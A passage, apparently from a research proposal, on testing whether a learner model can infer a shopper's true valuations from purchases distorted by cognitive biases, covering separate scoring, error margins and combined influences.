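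The learner should also estimate what Mara would pay without the influence, because a verdict alone doesn't establish what she values. For the wheel, the researchers can compare this estimate with the prices given by people who never saw the wheel. They should score the learner's ordinary price predictions separately. A system like Centaur might score highest on those predictions but do no better than chance on the verdicts, which would demonstrate the inversion problem.

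With 200 test cases and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, small enough to distinguish the rows. It would be larger if the learner tended to get cases of the same kind all right or all wrong. The last stage would combine several influences in the same purchase. A learner that judged each influence correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, should get all five right in 59% of five-influence purchases. If it got all five right in only 30%, it would have learned to recognise biases one at a time, as experimenters present them, but not in the mixtures that Mara meets in a shop.
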